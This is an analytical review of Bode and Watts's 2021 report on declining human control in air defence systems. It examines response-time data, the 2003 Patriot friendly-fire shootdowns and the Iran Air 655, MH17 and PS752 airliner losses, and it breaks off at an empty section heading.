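# "Meaning-less Human Control": Bode and Watts on air defence systems and autonomous weapons

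## What the report claims and how air defence systems work

Air defence systems are weapons that detect, track and shoot down aircraft, missiles or shells. Navies mount them on warships, and armies place them around bases and cities. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that 89 states operate them. Many can fire without waiting for an order, because their designers expected crews to be too slow against a fast missile. This makes them relevant to a United Nations debate about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Diplomats there mostly discuss future weapons, although warships have carried guns that can aim and fire themselves since about 1980.

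Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence systems have already weakened human control. Ingvild Bode was then an associate professor at the Centre for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts was a lecturer in politics and international relations at Hertfordshire University. The Centre published the report in February 2021 with Drone Wars UK, a British group that monitors military drones. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded the research. In a summary for the university under the same title, Bode (2021) linked the work to AutoNorms, a project Bode led on how military practice creates norms, funded by the European Research Council. Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 and Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the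 Royal United Services Institute, commented on their drafts.

### Two senses of "meaningless"

The hyphenated word "Meaning-less" in the title refers to two claims that Bode and Watts make about human control. The first is that in some engagements the operator cannot deliberate, because the system acts too fast, its tasks are too complex and the job demands too much of the person doing it. The operator may still press a button or hold a veto, but doing so has little bearing on whether the missile hits the right target. The second is that human control has become less meaningful over time, as engineers handed one task after another to software and operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Bode and Watts call the remaining job minimal but impossibly complex, because the operator has little to do while the system works but must catch its mistakes within seconds when it fails.

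These two claims need different evidence. One well-documented engagement can show that an operator had no real chance to think. Showing a decline requires comparing similar systems at different dates, since a crew with little control over a weapon may never have had more. Both claims are also narrower than the title suggests, because they concern particular decisions to fire in some situations and leave aside the control commanders exercise when they choose where to place a system and when to switch it on.

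Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people have real, informed influence over the use of force, beyond pressing a button at a computer's prompt. The phrase goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy. The government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this settled little, because a human sets some limits for even the most autonomous weapon. It asked for control over each individual attack, with at least three things in place:

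- the operator and the planners have enough information about the target, its surroundings, the aim of the mission and the likely effects;
- a person starts the attack by a positive action;
- those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Two years later Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. By then the phrase had spread, often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were applying it variously to whole weapon systems, to their critical functions or to single attacks.

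Bode and Watts stay close to the original meaning but set a stricter test. Following the scholar Lucy Suchman, they require people to deliberate about a target before every attack. A system that fires by itself fails that test however good its crew or software. Article 36 was less strict because it accepted that one attack may include several targets. An officer who switches on a ship's gun against an incoming salvo might count as starting a single attack, if the officer knows enough about what is in the air. But Article 36 had already raised concerns about ship-mounted anti-missile systems, warning that without a definition of adequate control, such weapons risked a slippery slope towards greater autonomy.

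### One engagement, step by step

An air defence system has four main parts: radars, a command module that processes their data, launchers, and the interceptors they fire. Bode and Watts divide an engagement into three stages.

**Detection and assessment.** A radar detects an object, which appears as a "track" on the operator's screen, and the system calculates its course and speed. The system compares these with the zones in which it may engage, which are based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also use IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment may also fail to answer. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire.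 A person or the system must then judge whether the track is a threat.

When several threats appear together, the command module prioritises them using preset parameters. Bode and Watts list no human operator at this stage. Software therefore influences the choice of target even when a person makes the final decision.

In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, once the operator has switched the system on, it can fire at anything that meets its preset criteria unless the operator stops it.

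These modes differ widely. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, describe an engagement with Rapier, a British short-range missile. The operator finds the aircraft through a telescope and keeps the crosshairs on it with a joystick while the missile steers into the line of sight. With MANTIS, a German gun system designed to protect bases in Afghanistan, soldiers assess the air picture and decide whether to activate the weapon. Once activated, it detects and engages targets without them, although they can shut it down if something goes wrong.

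Phalanx, the American naval gun, can engage threats automatically. Its search radar acquires a threat at ten miles and the software assigns it a priority. A second radar locks on at five miles. At about two miles the gun opens fire and continues until it has dealt with the threat, then turns to the next one or stops.

Accidents can still happen in manual mode. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E aircraft that was towing a practice target. A review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire too early.

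Bode and Watts argue that the usual picture of a supervisor with a veto depends on two assumptions. The first is that the operator has enough situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The second is that the operator knows enough about how the software selects and ranks threats to question its output. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it enough, makes operators less likely to question it. These problems remain in manual mode, because the person who authorises a launch may have little information beyond what is on the screen.

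### From approval to a brief veto

Bode and Watts describe what lies between full control and none using five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They combine these with the common labels "in the loop", for an operator who takes part in choosing and attacking each target, and "on the loop", for one who supervises and can intervene.

| Level | Who does what | Label in the report |
|---|---|---|
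| (a) | A human deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | In the loop |
| (b) | A human chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop |
| (c) | A program selects the target and needs human approval before attacking | On the loop |
| (d) | A program selects the target and gives a human a limited time to veto the attack | On the loop |
| (e) | A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | Out of the loop |

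If the operator does nothing, the weapon holds its fire under (c) and shoots under (d). Bode and Watts argue that this difference can vanish at machine speed. An operator with a few seconds and no independent information cannot examine the recommendation, so approval becomes routine and the only real choice left is whether to object in time. However, a weapon that needs approval will still wait for it, which matters when a crew is distracted or loses its data.

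Bode and Watts do not apply the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" consistently. Their table puts level (c) on the loop, but their account of the engagement sequence describes an operator who must approve the launch as in the loop. Elsewhere they match manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch, to levels (a) and (b), and automatic mode to (c) and (d). A crew that approves targets chosen by software could therefore be classed as either in or on the loop. The ambiguity affects the scope of their thesis because they judge control on the loop most harshly. If that category includes every launch that a human must approve, they are condemning a large part of what armed forces call manual operation, whereas a claim limited to the veto is narrower and easier to defend. India's ballistic missile defence system is a clear case of the veto, since people involved in its design described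 human intervention as necessary only to abort an interception.

### The catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts built an open-source catalogue to trace how far automation had gone. It covers 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated: 11 close-in systems, which give ships or bases a last line of defence; 11 area defence systems, which protect a wider zone; and 6 ballistic missile defence systems. They aimed to cover all three types, the main countries developing autonomous weapons, and designs from the 1970s to the present. They also deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners, as well as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which campaigners had treated as unproblematic. They dropped Russia's A-135 missile defence system because they found almost nothing public about its automation. Because the systems were selected this way, the catalogue can illustrate a practice across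 many countries but can't be used to calculate a rate or an average for air defence as a whole.

Much of each entry describes the system, including its history, its upgrades and what others have written about its automation. Bode and Watts use two measures as proxies for automation. The first is response time, the shortest time a system in automatic mode needs between detecting a target and engaging it. The second is the number of targets it can track or engage at once. They chose these partly because data existed and partly because militaries automated air defence to handle more targets than people could, and faster. The S-400 figures below come from their report and the others from Watts and Bode's catalogue.

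| System | Type | Response time | Reported capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashtan-M (Russia) | Close-in | 3–6 seconds | Engages 6 targets |
| MANTIS (Germany) | Close-in | 4–5 seconds | No data |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | Close-in | 4–6 seconds | Tracks 20, engages 4 |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | Close-in | 5–6 seconds | Tracks 30, prioritises 4 |
| Crotale (France) | Close-in | 6 seconds | Tracks 8 |
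| Rapier (UK) | Close-in | 6 seconds | Engages 2 |
| Phalanx (US) | Close-in | None found | Processes 6 |
| S-400 (Russia) | Area | 9–10 seconds | Engages up to 36 |
| Buk-M2 (Russia) | Area | 10–12 seconds | Engages 24 |
| HQ-9 (China) | Area | About 15 seconds | Tracks 100 |
| Patriot (US) | Area | None found | Tracks 100, guides 9 missiles |

Several close-in systems thus have response times of about six seconds, and Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target and, if necessary, abort the attack in that time. The question is fair if the person first learns of the threat when those seconds begin, but response time is less useful as a general measure of human control. Rapier has the same response time as Crotale, although according to the catalogue Rapier's operator keeps the sight on the target by hand. The S-400 responds more slowly than either but can take on many more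 targets. Close-in weapons also have to be quick because they meet threats late, so response time partly reflects what a weapon is for.

The evidence that human control has declined over time is even weaker. Most entries give only one response time. A few suggest that systems are getting faster. The Kashtan-M responds faster than the original Kashtan, and the naval Pantsir-M reportedly needs 3–5 seconds, compared with 4–6 for the Pantsir-S1. Other upgrades gave operators more information. A later Phalanx added stations where crews can visually identify helicopters, small boats and, on land, incoming threats before firing, and a new thermal camera on Crotale helps its crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Bode and Watts acknowledge the camera's benefit, and they describe only an apparent general trend towards less control in some targeting decisions. Their catalogue is better evidence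 of growing automation than of a steady loss of human influence.

The quality of the data also limits the report. Watts and Bode draw on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, think tanks, news reports and military reference websites. The Kashtan-M's response time comes from its maker and the Buk-M2's from Russia's state arms exporter, both of which have reason to advertise speed. Companies and governments also use "automatic" and "autonomous" differently, so similar words may describe different functions. Some of the report's conclusions go further than its sources support. Watts and Bode conclude that Crotale's operator has only a brief veto, but the passage they quote does not mention a veto over firing. It covers automation from detection to tracking and mentions an override of the software's choice of sensor.

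Bode and Watts acknowledge much of this and call their entries indicative rather than definite. Rules of engagement are largely secret and change with the conflict, so a system that can fire automatically may only ever be used in manual mode. The catalogue also does not record how long crews leave a system in automatic mode, and friendly or civilian aircraft may enter the area during that time.

Detection range, the target's speed and the crew's orders all affect how long an operator has to object, and none of them is part of the machine response time in the table. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second, so it would take about three-quarters of a minute to travel from ten miles, where Phalanx's search radar acquires it, to two miles, where the gun opens fire. At twice the speed of sound, it would take about 20 seconds. An operator who sees the track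 from the start has that long to object, but much less if the missile appears late or there are several at once.

A list of capabilities cannot show what a particular crew knew, believed or did, so Bode and Watts examine five shootdowns. Two were of friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries hit during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and three were of airliners.

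## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: two friendly aircraft shot down

The US Army first fielded Patriot, a long-range air defence system, in 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its main task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Between 22 March and 2 April, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew.

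Britain and the United States published summaries of their inquiries, but the full American reports are classified. Much of the remaining detail comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley drew on the classified inquiry documents for *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the people who operate them.

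### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent when the missile struck it at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

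Patriot's software had classified the track from its flight profile and other characteristics. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

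The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had little idea what else was in the air. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Bode and Watts repeat the phrase in their list of causes without explaining it, and a reader could easily think it refers to the software.

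The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. If they had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which could have prevented the accident. But their training discouraged waiting, and they had no second source of information to give them a reason to hesitate.

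Hawley says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while the ministry says they had one minute. The figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains the difference. The RAF board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, which is a reason to prefer its figure of one minute. If the crew had a minute, lack of information mattered at least as much as time pressure.

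Bode and Watts date the shootdown to 24 March. The Ministry of Defence puts it at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) also gives 22 March and names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

### The F-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, carrying out the order launched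 an interceptor. It switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed missile, detected the F-18 and shot it down.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board had judged with hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Hawley doubted that they knew for certain they had engaged an F-18.

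Bode and Watts treat faulty track classification as a major cause of both losses. In Hawley's 2017 account, though, the software had reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than mistaking the F-18 for one, and tighter classification criteria might not have helped. The case supports Bode and Watts in another way, because commanders had added a human step, but the person using it did not realise what it would do.

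It also helps resolve a contradiction in their report. They first describe automatic mode as nearly autonomous, with a human making the final launch decision, but then say that Patriot can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to ready. Hawley supports the second version. The battery's mode when it hit the Tornado is less clear. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode, while Hawley blames automatic mode for both accidents. So the crew either approved a mistaken recommendation or failed to veto one.

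### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The 18 percent error rate that Bode and Watts cite comes from these figures. With so few engagements, one fewer mistaken engagement would have lowered the rate to 10 percent, and one more would have raised it to 25 percent. If the engagements were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

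Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. That rate understates the danger if many of those flights never came near a battery. Trusting the software was so risky because there were so many friendly flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If the software had raised a false alarm on one sortie in 4,500, crews would have seen as many false missiles as real ones. The Board concluded that a largely automatic system with trusting operators suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq.

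Neither rate measures how well people supervised the software. Measuring that would require knowing how often Patriot raised a false alarm and the crew held fire. Bode and Watts quote a reporter embedded with Patriot units, who recalled that screens showed nonexistent missiles and labelled American aircraft as missiles. Few of those alarms ended in a launch, so the crews or the software must have dismissed the others.

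Bode and Watts write that in a third incident, on 25 March, an American F-16 pilot who had been warned that a radar was targeting the aircraft "destroyed" the Patriot battery responsible. The Defense Science Board says only that a US aircraft fired on a battery believed to be an enemy missile system. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the aircraft bombed a radar. Losing its radar could disable a battery, but neither of the other accounts supports the claim that the pilot destroyed the whole battery.

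### How supervision weakens control

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco explained the underlying problem in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), using research from aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

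Engineers often design systems by automating whatever they can and leaving the operator the tasks that are too difficult or expensive to automate. The operator then monitors the system instead of controlling it, and vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

The tasks left to operators may also have no clear connection to one another, which makes it hard to form a mental model, or working idea, of how the system gets from radar data to a recommendation. Without that model, operators can't easily tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Long periods without errors also encourage automation bias.

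When something does go wrong, the operator suddenly has too much to do. Within a minute or less, they must notice the problem, work out what is happening and decide whether to overrule the machine, perhaps using skills they rarely practise. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that people in this position notice faults later and take longer to act. They also cite a finding that failures do more damage when the automation is usually reliable. Automation often increases the need for training, because operators have to understand the software and be able to work without it.

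Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and crews were initially told not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army believed Patriot had performed well against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley (2017), the Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Bode and Watts report that the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. They also note that Patriot's success in the Gulf War was doubtful. Officially, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the overall share below 9 percent.

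This research gives good reasons to expect such accidents, but it explains less about what happened at each console. Hawley's team described its explanation as broad and did not retrace the operators' actions step by step. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, responded and fired, so the ministry's account offers little direct support for boredom as a cause. It fits misplaced trust and poor understanding of the software much better. Hawley's warning came before the accidents. He wrote a first version of the 2005 paper in 1992 and returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994).

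Bode and Watts cite a 1987 US statute under which missile defences such as Patriot may use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision". On its wording, the statute does not apply to Patriot. The text that Hawley quotes covers strategic defences against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, early in their flight, whereas Patriot is a tactical system that intercepts short-range missiles much later. Hawley also writes that the Army's requirement for "positive human control" had little effect because nobody had clearly defined it, and that officials considered it met even if the operator was little more than a "warm body" at the control station. This is valuable testimony about Army attitudes, but it does not show that the Army had interpreted the 1987 statute loosely.

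### Would better equipment and training have been enough?

Many of the faults behind the Tornado's loss could have occurred with far less automation. The aircraft's IFF was broken, and the battery lacked codes and communications equipment. Planners had also set the return route without accounting for where Patriot missiles could reach. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Fixing any one of several faults might have saved the crew. Patriot had also failed in 1991, when a Scud struck Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Ding (2024), in an article on military accidents, cites a US General Accounting Office report that attributed that failure to a software problem. On this view, the Army could have kept the automation but needed better software, working IFF and better-trained crews.

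Bode and Watts reply that rigorous training is necessary but cannot solve every problem, because nobody can test a system this complex in every situation it may meet. They add that tighter criteria may make the software miss a real missile that flies slightly slower or from an unexpected angle. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, improving situational awareness, and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions.

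In a field test that ended in 2006, the Army tried out PDB-6, a software build meant to correct problems from Iraq, together with a new coordination centre meant to give commanders a fuller picture. Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that cause them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still far too common. This is some evidence against relying on new software alone. It is weaker evidence for the claim that training is not enough, because the Army had prepared the test crews badly, and Hawley points out that poor preparation makes it impossible to separate the crew's failings from the system's.

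The F-18 shootdown is harder to explain as a simple equipment failure. Interference created the false track, but the missile launched because "ready" meant one thing to the director and another in the software. Requiring a separate command to fire would have prevented that mismatch from causing a launch, and would also have reduced automation at that moment. Hawley would keep automatic mode, since people approving every shot could not keep up with a large missile attack, but objects that Patriot's version was almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

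### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley thought getting approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles during the war, and the Air Force still held firing authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

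The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. It also taught operators how to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley considered the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But training did not become much longer, and the Army still moved people out of the job before they became truly proficient. Software upgrades continued, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recorded a trial of the next major build, PDB-7, between May 2012 and January 2013. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those in Iraq still occurred during tests of upgrades, particularly when operators faced something they had not rehearsed.

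That assessment is too old to show how well the Army trained Patriot crews in 2025 and 2026, how often those crews used automatic mode, or whether the Air Force still had to approve each launch.

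## Three airliners, and shootdowns since 2021

The airliner case that Bode and Watts examine most closely is Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot it down on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The computer had the right data but the crew misread it, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted software that was wrong.

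### Iran Air 655, minute by minute

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the ship's captain decided not to engage the jet. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to fire first. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airport was also a military airfield, and intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there and might attack over the 4 July weekend.

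Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's path and many of the buttons the operators pressed.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | On the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
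| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | About 4,000 ft | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers decides to wait |
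| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 ft | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 | About 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Bode and Watts say four minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, but the tapes show seven. Four minutes is roughly how long Rogers had after first hearing of a possible threat (Fogarty put it at three minutes and 40 seconds). General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute, because he spent most of those four minutes on the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. The crew was short of attention more than reaction time, so its problem differed from that of a close-in gun with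 a six-second response.

### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The crew made two separate mistakes, about what the aircraft was and about what it was doing.

The first began with IFF. Flight 655 was sending only a civilian code, known as Mode III. The operator who checked it selected the aircraft as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the area from which the IFF unit accepted replies stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand. Fogarty concluded that the unit had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal carried unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. The military code appeared once, briefly, and the main Aegis computers never recorded it. By then the label "F-14" was on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial,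 and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), a sailor also looked for the flight in the airline schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was 27 minutes late.

The second mistake is harder to explain. A petty officer responsible for updating the air picture kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also considered simpler errors. The sailor may have confused range with altitude, or called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the nearest display. Some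 of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell after the missiles hit.

A changed track number may have contributed. The *Vincennes* first tracked the aircraft as 4474, while the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked it as 4131. The ships' computers matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that the jet was descending at 450 knots.

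Fogarty's published timeline does not include that exchange, and the investigators ruled out a "crossover" in which two aircraft shared the number 4131. Somebody could still have used the old number, though. The tapes show that an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the aircraft assigned that number was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 385 knots, yet two of the crew remembered it flying at 445 or 450. The match suggests data about the wrong aircraft reached some people in the room, but it doesn't prove that Rogers was one of them.

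Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings.

### The frigate that held its fire

The *Sides*, which had no Aegis, tracked the airliner with its own radar and received the cruiser's data over a link. Its captain, David Carlson, recalled in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* that he judged the aircraft "not a threat". It was slow and climbing, it gave off no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship.

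The two ships were in different situations, so comparing them does not show that the *Sides* crew got it right because they had less automation. The *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was going to pass it by, whereas it was flying almost straight at the *Vincennes*. Carlson was also only partly right. Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but in Carlson's own account he still thought it was an F-14, though a harmless one. Sailors elsewhere in the same room had read the civilian code and concluded that it was a pilgrim flight, but Carlson did not find this out until after the missiles had hit. One of the sailors told the investigators that he and a colleague had reported it to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

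When Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, he began to doubt himself. The *Vincennes* had Aegis and an intelligence team, so he thought Rogers "must know something I don't know" and did not object. This is some of the best evidence for automation bias in the incident, and it comes from the ship without Aegis. Carlson trusted Rogers's conclusion because he assumed it was based on the ship's equipment, but Rogers was relying on what people were telling him.

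### Machine right, people wrong

Fogarty's findings suggest a different conclusion from Bode and Watts's. He found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Leaks from the inquiry led to headlines such as Time's *Blaming men not machines*. On this view, the crew should have relied more on the computer, and an automatic warning that the reported altitude contradicted the radar might have saved 290 lives.

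Others cite the case as an example of "under-trust", in which operators ignore correct information. Bode and Watts answer that the fault lay in the interaction between people and machine. The investigation's findings support their view. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude. It appeared only as a number on smaller displays, so people had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. The IFF unit that stayed pointed at the airport and the reused track number could also easily mislead a busy crew. The Navy spent seven years on research afterwards and redesigned parts of the displays.

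That diagnosis of this accident is convincing. It lends less support to the report's wider thesis, because people, not Aegis, identified the airliner as hostile and chose to fire on it. They even had trouble getting the weapon to respond. One operator pressed a button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong keys. In the report's own terms, a human was in the loop, with minutes to act and access to accurate data.

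The explanation also covers opposite errors. Bode and Watts see a failure of interaction both when Patriot crews believed a system that was wrong and when the *Vincennes* crew overlooked one that was right. If too much trust and too little trust both support the thesis, it needs some other way to show that automation, rather than stress or poor design, weakened control. Bode and Watts also blur the contrast between the cases by describing the *Vincennes* display inconsistently. Their case study correctly says that the system showed Flight 655 ascending. Twelve pages later, when they compare the case with Patriot, they write that the instruments were "correctly displaying" a descent. Taken literally, that would mean the crew's report was accurate.

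Orders and command style offer a rival explanation, since a captain with a much simpler radar could have created the same crisis. Ships had local instructions to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist had corrected afterwards. Crowe noted that without the F-14 label the airliner would have stayed in that category and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Carlson blamed Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported Carlson's published claim that officers in the area knew the ship for its aggressiveness and had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, which turned towards it only after Rogers had permission to fire.

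### MH17 and PS752

Much less is known about the crews that shot down the other two airliners, so we can learn less about automation from these cases. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Bode and Watts cite evidence that the launcher was in territory held by pro-Russian separatists and was operating without its battery's radar and command vehicles, so its crew probably had no connection to civilian air traffic data. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the region in the previous four weeks, and some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a military transport.

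Bode and Watts say that the level of human control is uncertain and that the launcher may have been in automatic or semi-automatic mode. They quote an analyst who says that everything is automatic "after the launch starts", but that describes what happens once someone has chosen a target. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in obtaining and deploying the missile system. The court did not establish who fired the missile or why, so the central question for a study of human control is still open.

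Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. Iranian air defences were on their highest alert and had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. The crew of a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range system, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach headquarters.

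Here Bode and Watts argue that the system was probably in manual mode. Iran said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, and the two fly so differently that the software should not have classified one as the other. The inference is reasonable but awkward for their thesis, because it implies that the automatic classification might have been better than the operator's.

Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report of 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the system gave the wrong direction for the airliner, which seemed to be approaching the city. The operator then fired without the permission that the procedures required. A Canadian government team, also in 2021, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated and criticised Iran's command and control over its missile units. A working radio link or a properly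 aligned launcher might have prevented the shootdown whatever the level of automation. But like the crew that shot down the Tornado, this one was cut off from headquarters, expected missiles and had only its own screen to go on.

### Can training preserve control?

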